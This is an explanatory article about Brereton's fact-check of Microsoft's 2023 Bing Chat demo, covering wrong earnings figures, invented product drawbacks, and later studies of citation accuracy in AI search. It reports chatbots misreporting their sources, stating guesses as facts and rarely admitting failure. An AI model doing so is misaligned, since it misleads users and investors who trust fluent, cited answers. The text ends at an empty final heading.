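# Dmitri Brereton's fact-check of Microsoft's Bing demo and what it was taken to show

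## What did Brereton find wrong in the Bing demo?

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that wrote answers to questions instead of only listing links. Six days later Dmitri Brereton, a software engineer who writes about search engines, published a blog post showing that several answers in the presentation were wrong. The worst was a summary of a clothing company's earnings in which most of the figures did not match the company's own report. People have since used the post to argue that chatbots with web search still distort what they find, that companies racing each other demonstrated products without checking them, and that readers trust an answer because it is fluent.

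### The presentation and the post

The new Bing, also known as Bing Chat and later as Copilot, was a generative search engine, which wrote answers from web pages and cited them. Microsoft built it with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, by combining web search with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Grounding means giving the model retrieved text, such as search results or an open web page, and instructing it to base its answer on that text. A statement the text does not support is ungrounded, even if it is true. A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in its sources.

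Nearly 100 journalists and analysts attended the event at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, according to Oreskovic (2023) in *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*. Yusuf Mehdi, the corporate vice president in charge of search, ran through the queries and told the audience that the searches were real but that Microsoft had recorded them the day before, as Kniskern recounts in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) promised that the new Bing "cites all its sources" and advertised the task that would cause the most trouble, summarising a long financial report and then comparing it with a competitor's. But the company's help page warned that Bing would sometimes misrepresent the information it found, as quoted in SlashGear's *Microsoft's New Bing Goof Isn't Going To Help AI Skepticism*.

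Brereton told CNBC that he wasn't looking for errors and found them only when he looked more closely to write a comparison of Microsoft's launch with Google's launch of its own chatbot, Bard, in the same week. CNBC's report ran in Australia as the South Western Times' *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*. Brereton needed no special access to check the answers. He read them on the screen and compared them with the pages that Bing cited. Where an answer described a bar, he looked up photographs and reviews. The text of his post survives in the AI Incident Database as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023).

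The post covers three of Mehdi's demonstrations. Kniskern writes that Brereton "had no issues" with three earlier queries, about Mexican painters, Super Bowl parties and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda, but the post does not discuss those queries.

### The pet vacuum

One query in the demo was for the pros and cons of the three best-selling pet vacuums. Bing's answer listed limited suction power, a short 16-foot cord, and enough noise to scare pets as drawbacks of the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum. Brereton checked the cited article on the website of the home-improvement channel HGTV and found nothing about suction or noise. The vacuum in the article had no cord, and the top Amazon reviewer praised the product for being quiet. He concluded that the whole list of drawbacks was "completely made up information".

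Brereton overstated his criticism about the cord. Bissell sells a corded vacuum under the same name, and Warren easily found a written review and a video of a version with a 16-foot cord, as he reported in his Verge article, *Microsoft's Bing AI, like Google's, also made dumb mistakes during first demo*. Readers made the same point in the comments under Brereton's post. Brereton added a note accepting that the corded version exists and "may actually be noisy". Warren thought Bing had drawn on several pages without listing them all and had merged two products into one, but he said he did not know exactly which page Bing had used.

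So Bing had not invented at least the cord, but its citation was still wrong. It led to a cordless vacuum and an article that supported none of the three drawbacks. A shopper could have rejected that vacuum because of a flaw in a different one. Brereton had checked the answer against its citation, which was the right way to test whether the citation supported it. Showing that a claim had no basis anywhere would have taken a much wider search, which he had not done.

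### The Mexico City bars

After producing a five-day itinerary for Mexico City, Bing answered the next question, "Where is the nightlife?", by recommending five places. Brereton thought the description of Guadalajara de Noche was accurate. He agreed that El Marra was vibrant and colourful, but suspected that Bing had its opening hours wrong. Bing also said that El Marra had no ratings or reviews yet, but he found a great many.

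His objections to the other three vary in strength. Bing said customers of Cecconi's Bar could book a table and read the menu on a website, but Brereton was certain that no such website existed. Bing also described Primer Nivel Night Club as popular with a young crowd. He found only one TripAdvisor review of it, from 2014, no Facebook reviews after 2016, and no mention on TikTok. This is good reason to doubt the description, but it doesn't prove that Bing hallucinated the details, and Brereton wrote only that it seemed to have done so.

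The problem with Bing's description of El Almacen was what it left out. Brereton allowed that the bar might be rustic or charming, as described, but the answer omitted that it is a gay bar, one of the oldest in the city. It also included no ratings or reviews, although the bar has 500 reviews on Google. Brereton thought this might be a limit of Bing's sources. Such omissions are hard to catch by checking citations, because every sentence can match its source while the description as a whole misleads a visitor.

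Much of this part of the post relies on Brereton's impressions from photographs and on the absence of recent reviews. This part alone would not have been enough to support his argument.

### The Gap and Lululemon figures

The financial demonstration is much stronger evidence. Mehdi opened the American clothing company Gap's earnings release for the third quarter of fiscal 2022 and asked Bing for the key takeaways. Bing had one source, which was open in the browser and contained exact figures. According to CNBC, Mehdi said of the result, "Very cool. A massive time savings." He then asked for a table comparing Gap with the sportswear maker Lululemon.

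Companies often publish both a reported figure, which follows standard accounting rules, and an adjusted figure, which leaves out one-off items. Gap had two such items that quarter, a $53 million impairment charge (a write-down) on its Yeezy Gap clothing line and an $83 million gain from selling a distribution centre in Britain. The table below compares the figures in Bing's two answers with the releases from Gap Inc. (2022) and lululemon (2022). A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

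| Company and measure | Bing's answer | Reported figure | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% | none |
| Gap, gross margin | 37.4%, labelled adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap, change in merchandise margin | down 370 basis points | down 480 basis points | down 370 basis points |
| Gap, operating margin | 5.9%, labelled adjusted | 4.6% | 3.9% |
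| Gap, diluted earnings per share | $0.42, labelled adjusted | $0.77 | $0.71 |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million | none |
| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion | none |
| Gap, sales outlook | full-year growth in the low double digits | fourth quarter down by mid-single digits | none |
| Gap, operating margin outlook | about 7% | no forecast | no forecast |
| Gap, earnings per share outlook | $1.60 to $1.75 | no forecast | no forecast |
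| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | none |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | no adjustment this quarter |
| Lululemon, diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | no adjustment this quarter |
| Lululemon, cash | correct | $352.6 million | none |
| Lululemon, inventory | correct | $1.7 billion | none |

Bing's summary began by correctly reporting net sales and a 1% rise in comparable sales. Brereton thought these statements were accurate probably because the text came straight from Gap's release. The summary also gave Gap's own reasons for the fall in merchandise margin, which were heavier discounting and higher commodity prices.

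Gap reported a gross margin of 37.4% including the Yeezy charge, but Bing described that figure as excluding the charge. A quick check can miss this kind of error because a search of the release for "37.4%" finds the number.

Brereton made a mistake of his own in the same passage, though it drew less attention than the vacuum error. He wrote that the merchandise margin had fallen by 480 basis points after adjustment for the impairment charge. Gap's release gives 480 as the reported figure and 370 as the adjusted one. Bing therefore had the correct adjusted figure, 370, in a sentence about adjusted results.

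Journalists who repeated the check also made mistakes. The Fortune article *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) gave Lululemon's adjusted operating margin as 19.4%, and CNBC gave its adjusted earnings as $1.62 per share. Both numbers are in Lululemon's release, but in the column for the third quarter of 2021. Bing's answers were still wrong, but these mistakes suggest that earnings releases, which show several versions of each number side by side, are easier to misread than Brereton's phrase "a simple financial document" implies.

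The most serious error was about Gap's outlook. According to Bing's summary, Gap had reaffirmed its full-year guidance and expected sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage. Gap had withdrawn its full-year outlook in August, as CNBC noted, and warned in its November release that fourth-quarter sales could fall, so an investor who relied on the summary would have been wrong about the direction of sales.

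### Invented numbers, or numbers from somewhere else?

Brereton called the operating margin of 5.9% "completely made up". The number doesn't appear in the release, but it can be calculated from figures that do. Gap reported operating income of $186 million. Adding back the $53 million charge and subtracting the $83 million gain leaves $156 million, or 3.9% of net sales, which is the adjusted margin Gap published. Adding back the charge but failing to subtract the gain gives $239 million, or 5.9% of net sales.

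Bing's answer described its figure as adjusted for impairment charges and restructuring costs. Gap's adjustments include no restructuring costs, so that part of the description was false. The match may be chance, and Microsoft has published nothing that shows how the model reached the number. If the model did reach it this way, the figure was a partial adjustment that Gap never reported, which is still an error but not entirely made up.

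The same approach fails for the earnings of $0.42 per share, which Bing's answer described as also adjusted for tax. Without the large tax benefit in Gap's results, reported earnings come to about $0.46 per share and adjusted earnings to about $0.38.

Brereton allowed that the guidance might have come "from a separate document", and older Gap releases give some reason to think that part of it did. On 27 May 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year, exactly the range in Bing's answer. But it also forecast an operating margin of about 6%, not Bing's "about 7%", and sales growth in the low-to-mid twenties. One quarter later, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast a reported operating margin of about 7.0%, but by then the company had raised its earnings forecast well above Bing's range. Neither document matches Bing's figure for sales growth, which was in the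 low double digits.

Both endpoints of the range match the May 2021 figures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least this part of the guidance was probably old and not invented. It is unknown whether the model retrieved the old release during the search or learned the figures in training.

The other matches are weaker. Gap Inc. (2018) reported earnings of $0.42 per share and $1.4 billion in cash and short-term investments for the first quarter of that year. Both figures match Bing's answers, but the operating margin, 6.1%, does not. Gap issues four such releases a year, each with dozens of numbers, so two matches in a release nearly five years old could easily be coincidence. Lululemon's release on Business Wire for the second quarter of 2021 has adjusted earnings of $1.65 per share, the figure in Bing's table. Its margins, 58.1% and 20.6%, are close to Bing's 58.7% and 20.7% but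 don't match them.

Whether Bing invented the forecast or took it from another document hardly matters to someone reading the summary. A 2021 forecast presented as one that Gap had just reaffirmed is as false as a fabricated one, and the open page supported neither. The difference matters for diagnosing the error, because inventing numbers and mixing up documents are different failures of grounding, and "made up" describes only the first.

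### A second check, published the same day

Other people also compared the demo with its sources. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba, published their own list of errors in a blog post on 13 February (Chia, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and later in a paper, *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023). Kniskern mentions that someone who had published another check accused Brereton of plagiarism. Brereton denied it and said that several people had had the same idea. The Singapore group's list overlaps with his on Gap, Lululemon and the bars, but it also includes errors he missed and leaves out the vacuum.

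Zhao and colleagues sorted what they found into three types: claims that conflict with the cited source, claims that do not appear in the cited source, and claims that have no cited source and disagree with several other web pages. Bing's figure for Gap's gross margin is an example of the first type, and its claim about the vacuum's noise is an example of the second. Its description of El Almacen fits none of the three, because the classification does not cover true descriptions that omit an important fact. The researchers did find a similar case, in which Bing's list of supplies for a children's cardboard guitar project left out scissors, construction paper and several other items listed on the cited website.

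The researchers' most striking example was Bing's answer to a question about top Japanese poets. It gave the wrong birth and death dates for Eriko Kishida and called her a playwright and essayist. According to the Wikipedia page the researchers checked, she was a children's author and translator who lived from 1929 to 2011. Bing also listed Gackt, a rock singer, among the poets, though the page it cited doesn't mention him publishing a poem.

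They tested the nightlife answer more concretely than Brereton had, by looking up opening hours. Bing gave El Almacen's closing time as 11 p.m., but the listings they consulted gave 3 a.m. Even the hours for Guadalajara de Noche, the one recommendation Brereton had accepted, didn't match. Bing gave them as 8 p.m. to 3 a.m., while TripAdvisor had the bar opening at 5.30 p.m. and closing by 1.30 a.m. Bar listings go out of date, so a single mismatch means little, but the researchers found wrong hours for almost all the places on the list.

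Besides the stage presentation, the researchers checked 12 example answers that Microsoft had published on its website. They counted at least 21 passages with no factual basis in the cited sources. The count is significant because Microsoft chose the examples itself, presumably to show the product at its best. The researchers do not report how many claims the 12 answers contained, so the count does not give an error rate. Some of the 21 passages may also be true, even though the cited sources do not support them.

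Brereton's check and the one by Zhao and colleagues disagree on some of the financial figures, and the companies' releases settle most of the differences. Zhao and colleagues wrote that "all the key figures" in the Gap summary were inaccurate. Brereton said the same when introducing the case, but then marked the sentence about net sales as "totally correct", which it was. Zhao and colleagues also described the comparison table as half wrong, with errors in three of the six figures for each company. They were right about Lululemon, where the two margins and the earnings per share were wrong. For Gap, they listed the operating margin, earnings per share and cash, but missed the inventory, which Bing's table gave as $1.9 billion instead of $3.04 billion. Brereton and CNBC both caught that error. In total, four of the figures for Gap were wrong, and seven of the twelve in the whole table.

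## Can a chatbot that searches the web still misreport its sources?

Within days, journalists presented Brereton's findings as examples of hallucination. CNBC, in the report that the South Western Times republished, attributed the errors to the tendency of language models "to simply make stuff up". Knight (2023) gave a similar explanation in WIRED's *What Chatbot Bloopers Reveal About the Future of AI*, crediting the discovery to "one keen-eyed pundit" without naming Brereton. He also muddled the Gap error, writing that Bing had mistaken gross margin for unadjusted gross margin, which are the same figure. Bing had presented the unadjusted margin as the adjusted one.

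Few later references to Brereton's fact-check are known. The software developer Simon Willison put it first in his account of Bing's early troubles. Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about software, included the post alongside academic papers in a list of references on hallucination, the only such list known to cite it. Entry 504 in the AI Incident Database covers the demo, with Brereton's post as its only report. An automatic classifier filed the entry under false or misleading information, and the entry lists Microsoft as the party harmed.

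The case mattered because engineers expected grounding to prevent such errors. Grounding a model in fetched text is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Memon and West (2024) note in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* that its inventors proposed it to minimise hallucination. In the Gap demonstration, Bing didn't even have to find the right page, because Mehdi had already opened it.

Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor at New York University, said in NYU's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot is also offering bad results* that the chatbot's output is always uncertain because the underlying model is probabilistic. That applies equally to its correct answers, so it doesn't explain why Bing gave Gap's net sales correctly but got its operating margin wrong.

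### How the new Bing built an answer

A fuller account of the product appeared two months after the demo in Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper about its safeguards. It describes the following process:

1. The user types a prompt.
2. Bing runs one or more web searches and ranks the pages by features such as relevance, credibility and freshness.
3. Bing sends the model the prompt, the recent conversation, text from the top search results and the "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions. These include an instruction to ground the answer in the search results.
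4. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, writes the answer, and Bing displays it with references to the pages.

This description includes no step that compares the finished answer with the pages. The metaprompt instructs the model to rely on the pages, but Microsoft acknowledged that an answer might still include information "not present in its input sources". To limit the damage from such errors, the company relied on the references and on a notice advising people to check them.

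The vacuum answer may have gone wrong during the search. If Warren guessed correctly that Bing merged two products, the search probably returned pages about both Bissell vacuums, and the language model attributed one vacuum's cord to the other.

Explaining the Gap figures requires a further assumption, that the open page took the place of the search results. If so, the mislabelled gross margin of 37.4% probably reached the model, since the number is in Gap's release. The model may have received both this reported margin and the adjusted one, 38.7%, and confused them. Or it may have received a part of the release that contained only the reported margin, and added the word "adjusted" itself. The answer would be the same in both cases, but sending more of the release would help only if the adjusted margin had been missing.

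Errors can also enter through the conversation. Under Microsoft's definition, a statement is grounded if the recent conversation supports it, even if no web page does. Bing's table comparing Gap with Lululemon repeated the false operating margin of 5.9% from the earlier summary. The repeated figure could count as grounded because it was already part of the conversation.

### Four times more source text

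About a week after the launch, Microsoft said it planned to "4x increase the grounding data" it sent to the model for questions with factual answers, "such as numbers from financial reports". The plan appeared in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing that mentions neither Gap nor Brereton. Still, the plan makes little sense unless Microsoft believed that the model had been receiving too little text, probably because Bing passed on only parts of long documents. This is an inference, but it fits the Gap summary, which follows the release closely in some sentences and departs from it completely in others.

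Missing text would explain why the model lacked a number, but not why it wrote one anyway. Memon and West found the same behaviour in a simpler case in early 2024, when they asked two generative search engines, Perplexity and Arc Search, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both produced confident explanations with citations that didn't support them. OpenAI researchers later argued that the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If they are right, giving a model more source text means it lacks information less often, but doesn't stop it from guessing when it does.

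Giving a model extra text also doesn't stop it from misusing that text. In November 2023 Memon and West typed "problems with abort" into Google's experimental generative search. The answer cited a Texas Tribune article for the claim that abortion was associated with a fourfold risk of infection. The article gave that figure for women whose waters had broken early and who continued the pregnancy under observation, compared with women who ended it, so the answer reversed the finding.

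Memon and West think "hallucination" is the wrong word for such a mix-up, because the system has lost the context of a real statement rather than created a new one. They acknowledge that other researchers use the word for it. On their view, the word is also wrong for Gap's mislabelled gross margin, although that answer misled the reader just as much.

### From examples to rates

In *Microsoft's Bing AI demo called out for several errors*, Kelly described two of the tests CNN ran in the week of Brereton's post. In the first, CNN asked Bing for Meta's fourth-quarter results. Bing cited the press release but reported that revenue had risen from the year before to $34.12 billion, when it had fallen to $32.17 billion. In the second, CNN asked for the pros and cons of the best baby cribs. Bing drew mostly on a Healthline article but credited one crib with a "water-resistant mattress pad" that the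 article didn't mention.

These closely match the Gap and vacuum errors, and they came from the live product instead of a recorded demo. Willison (2023) reported that Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, had found similar problems with news. One Bing answer dated an Ohio train derailment to 9 February, when it had happened on 3 February. But Kelly didn't report how many tests CNN had run, and a handful of failures can't show how common such errors were.

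*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), a Stanford University study, was the first large measurement of this problem. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four products between late February and late March 2023, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They paid 34 people to compare the answers with the pages cited.

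They used two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statements they are attached to. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has two citations that each fully support it, the second has one citation to a page about something else, and the third has none. One of the three sentences is fully supported, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%. Citations that each support only half of a sentence also count towards precision if together they support all of it.

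Averaged over the four products, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The products differed widely:

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat accounts for much of the low average recall. The mean for the other three is 65%. Bing had the best precision, and Liu and colleagues suggest this was largely because its answers copied or closely paraphrased the cited pages. Brereton had offered the same explanation for the accurate sentences at the start of the Gap summary. Bing's main weakness in the audit was that its citations didn't fully support about four in ten of its sentences.

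Recall also depended on the type of question. It averaged 63.4% on Google queries that had a short answer in Wikipedia, but 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions, which few web pages answer directly. The researchers suspect that unsupported statements are more common when the search finds nothing that answers the question, which fits the idea that models fill gaps in their sources.

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. Recall falls when a correct sentence has no citation and rises when a false one is copied from an unreliable page. The figures describe products from early 2023, and later studies tested very different systems.

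### News questions in 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots could identify the source of a quotation, and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

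The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to the new Bing, declined more questions than it answered. The other tools tested were Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok 2.

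Links were often useless even when the tool had found the right article. CJR reported that 154 of Grok 3's citations, across 200 prompts, led to error pages. OpenAI and Microsoft replied without addressing the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citations, and Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to web crawlers.

This test is weak evidence of whether a chatbot can summarise a page it has open, because finding an article from an excerpt is a different task, some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and the researchers ran each query only once. The results are better evidence of how rarely the tools reported failure.

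Journalists tested something closer to Brereton's concern in a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

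They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems.

The results for Gemini show why sourcing and accuracy problems need separate counts. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers. The EBU raises the possibility that the wording of the test may have contributed to Gemini's sourcing problems. The journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible, and Gemini often credited that organisation without linking to it.

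In some of the errors, as in the Gap summary, the source contained the correct information. One Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she said "savage pay cuts". Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

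The BBC had run a smaller test on answers from December 2024, so its own results allow a rough comparison over six months. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a drop of that size could be chance, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share of Copilot's answers with sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The overall improvement is harder to interpret because the questions and methods were not identical and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of several assistants.

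The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Readers can easily check many of the judgements against the published examples, though what counts as "significant" is a matter of opinion. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 round is the latest known.

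### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The most recent figures are for AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. The AI start-up Oumi tested them for *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, a New York Times article published in April 2026. The Decoder reported that Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after it had switched to Gemini 3.

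Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land. But Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. The share that they did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, as The Decoder reported. Multiplying these figures together gives the share of all answers in each group:

| Result | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
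| Wrong | 15% | 9% |
| Correct, but not fully supported by the links | 31% | 51% |
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Readers who believed every answer were therefore better off in February than in October, but those who tried to check the answers by following the links were worse off, because the links fully confirmed a correct answer less often.

The New York Times called the unsupported answers "ungrounded", but Oumi compared them with the linked pages, which may not be all the text that the model received. Gemini 3 may also rely more on what it learned in training, or it may write longer answers with more details that the linked pages might not include. Readers can't tell from the published percentages which of these explanations apply.

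Google said the study had "serious holes". It also pointed to problems in the benchmark, which OpenAI built, and said Google's ranking and safety systems screen out poor sources, according to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*. The benchmark is not a sample of ordinary searches, so 9% is not the error rate for a typical user. That weakens The New York Times' estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which applies the benchmark's error rate to more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate also depends on how many searches produce an AI Overview, and *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cautions that such totals are hard to determine. Flaws in the questions matter less for the comparison between October and February, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

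## Did Microsoft skip the checks because it was racing Google?

The charge that Microsoft cut corners to beat Google combines three claims: nobody checked the demo, Microsoft knew the product was unreliable, and competition was the reason. There is good evidence that Microsoft knew Bing made mistakes, but much less about who checked the demo or why the errors got through.

### Did anyone check the demo?

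Microsoft had time to check. Mehdi had run his searches the day before he presented them, and he said they were recorded so that "you don't have to watch me type every query", Kniskern reports. Gap's release was open in the browser. Checking the summary's ten or so figures against it would have taken a few minutes, and anyone who found a mistake could have run the search again or picked another company.

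Willison (2023), in *Bing*, called it "baffling" that the mistakes had reached a big launch demo and asked, "Did no-one think to fact check the examples in advance?" Brereton was "shocked" that the Bing team had presented its recording so confidently. Neither man had inside knowledge. A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company was aware of Brereton's findings, had analysed them and expected mistakes during the preview. In a longer version, which Kniskern published, the company added that thousands of users had "found significant value" in the product. Microsoft didn't say in either version whether anyone had compared the answers with their sources.

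The lapse is therefore an inference from the errors, though a fairly safe one. If someone found them, Microsoft still let Mehdi praise the answers in front of journalists and analysts who could have looked up the release. A superficial check is easier to believe, since someone who looked up only the first few numbers might have found nothing wrong. A slip on one busy day is less likely, because the Singapore researchers also found unsupported passages in the examples on Microsoft's website.

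Microsoft did test the product. Its April 2023 paper describes tests of GPT-4 that began in late summer 2022, followed by "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing itself before the preview. In red teaming, experts deliberately try to make a system fail. Other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking it, and the company developed a measure of ungrounded content. But tests like these estimate how a system behaves over many conversations, and someone still has to compare a particular answer about Gap with Gap's release to find out whether it is right.

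### What did Microsoft know?

Microsoft told users on launch day that Bing would make mistakes. Hollister's *New Microsoft Bing will sometimes misrepresent the info it finds* quotes the FAQ, which warned that Bing might give answers that "sound convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate". Kelly reported that Mehdi said that week, "we'll make our share of mistakes", and pointed to a feedback button Microsoft had added for that reason.

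Another passage in the same list attributed inaccurate results to "the web content summarised", which Hollister called "a bit of a cop-out". The Gap error in the demo was a different fault, because Gap's release was accurate and Bing misreported it. The admission that Bing would "sometimes misrepresent the information it finds" describes that error exactly.

About three months before the demo, Microsoft already knew that hallucination was a likely problem and believed it could measure it. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said in an interview published as Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI* that the company received the new OpenAI model in summer 2022. Its testers identified hallucination as one of the main problems to expect, she said. "By November we'd figured out how we can measure them", she said of such problems.

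It is less clear whether Microsoft knew that earnings reports were a particular weakness. In the April paper, Microsoft wrote that its "early evaluations" suggested ungrounded results might be more common for some subjects. It listed calculations, exact dates, prices and financial information such as company earnings, which is close to a description of the Gap demonstration. But this version of the paper came two months after the demo, and Microsoft did not date the evaluations. The plan to send the model more text from sources such as financial reports dates from about a week after the launch, but Brereton had already published his post by then. Microsoft may have learned of the weakness from its own tests, from early users or from him.

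Some critics point to complaints from earlier trials. Semafor found a Microsoft forum post by a user in India whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had written that there was "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The customer service representative who replied to the post asked whether the complaint was about Bing at all, which suggests that it never reached the engineers. The thread therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft had known about the bot's flaws since November 2022, as The Decoder concluded.

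The complaint was mostly about rudeness but partly about accuracy. The user had shown the bot a tweet by Elon Musk as evidence that Musk had bought Twitter, and the bot dismissed the tweet as a fake. As with the Gap summary, the bot failed to use evidence that the user had supplied.

Warnings from Microsoft's own staff are better evidence. The New York Times described them in April 2023, in an article that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In 2022, ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could "erode the factual foundation of modern society". Some staff argued that a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave untrue details. Crampton replied that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. That may well be true, but Bing's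 answer about Gap was wrong even with the source open.

OpenAI reportedly urged caution too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that Microsoft went ahead "despite warnings that it might take time to minimise the inaccurate and strange responses", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The Journal's sources were people familiar with the partnership, which had become tense. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to prefer a slower launch, since ChatGPT competed with Bing for users.

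In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz alleged in The New Yorker that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their report. Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that its Indian tests began in late 2020 with "earlier models", which doesn't rule out a later test with GPT-4. If Farrow and Marantz are right, Microsoft had already bypassed one safety review before the launch. Their allegation doesn't concern the accuracy of the demo.

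### "Knowingly released a broken product"

The harshest version of the charge is a sentence that Brereton may or may not have written. Website Planet's *AI-Powered Bing Makes Errors in Demo Just Like Rival Bard* (2023) quotes his post as saying that "Microsoft knowingly released a broken product for short-term hype". The sentence does not appear in the AI Incident Database's copy of the post, or in the passages that Popular Science's *Microsoft’s take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy* quoted that week, which match the conclusion of the archived copy.

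Brereton revised the post to add the note about the corded vacuum. Website Planet's article and the archived text both include that correction, so it doesn't show which reflects the later version. He could have added or removed the sentence afterwards, or Website Planet could have misquoted him. In the archived conclusion he wrote that Bing was "definitely not ready for launch" and called the demo a "trick" that had worked. "Trick" hints at deception, but he gave no evidence that anyone at Microsoft had known the answers were wrong.

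"Knowingly" is fair if it means that Microsoft knew its product sometimes misreported sources, because the company said so. No published evidence shows that Microsoft knew the Gap figures were false when Mehdi presented them.

### Does a warning excuse the demo?

Microsoft's defence is that the new Bing was a preview. Nadella told CNBC that it was "important not to be in a lab", adding, "You have to get these things out safely." His argument is reasonable, because no group of testers can anticipate millions of conversations. Microsoft let people in from a waiting list and required them to sign in for full access, which made abuse easier to stop. It also showed citations so that readers could check the answers, and Brereton caught the vacuum error by following one.

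Crampton said the company had released Bing in stages because it expected new problems once outsiders tried it. The Decoder criticized the launch but acknowledged a broader version of this argument, that large models may benefit society only if companies develop them with the public. Microsoft also acted quickly on some of what it learned, as the plan for more source text shows.

The preview started small, but Microsoft planned to extend access to millions within weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported on launch day. More than a million people signed up in the first 48 hours, according to the South Western Times. Popular Science reported that Hegde, the NYU professor, thought the company had launched the technology far too early.

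But even if the preview was justified, that doesn't excuse the demo. Releasing a product to outsiders can reveal failures its makers didn't foresee, though Microsoft could have discovered on its own that Bing's inventory figure for Gap differed from the one in Gap's release.

Microsoft's warnings are not an adequate defense against the criticism either, because they conflict with Mehdi's claim that Bing saves time. He showed the audience a table in which seven of the twelve figures were wrong and said, "Look how amazing this is," and then, "Think how much time that would've taken otherwise." Anyone who followed Microsoft's advice to double-check the facts would have had to look up all twelve figures in the two companies' releases, which is the work the table was supposed to save.

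Microsoft encouraged users to try the same task. Its *Bing preview experience guide* (2023) suggested asking for "Key takeaways from this document" when viewing a PDF, and again recommended the tool for financial reports. The guide also warned that Bing could give inaccurate results and told readers to use their best judgment. This general warning gave investors no reason to distrust an earnings summary more than a recipe. The April paper gave one, but few people who wanted a quick summary would have read a technical account of Bing's safeguards first.

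### The Bard error and Alphabet's shares

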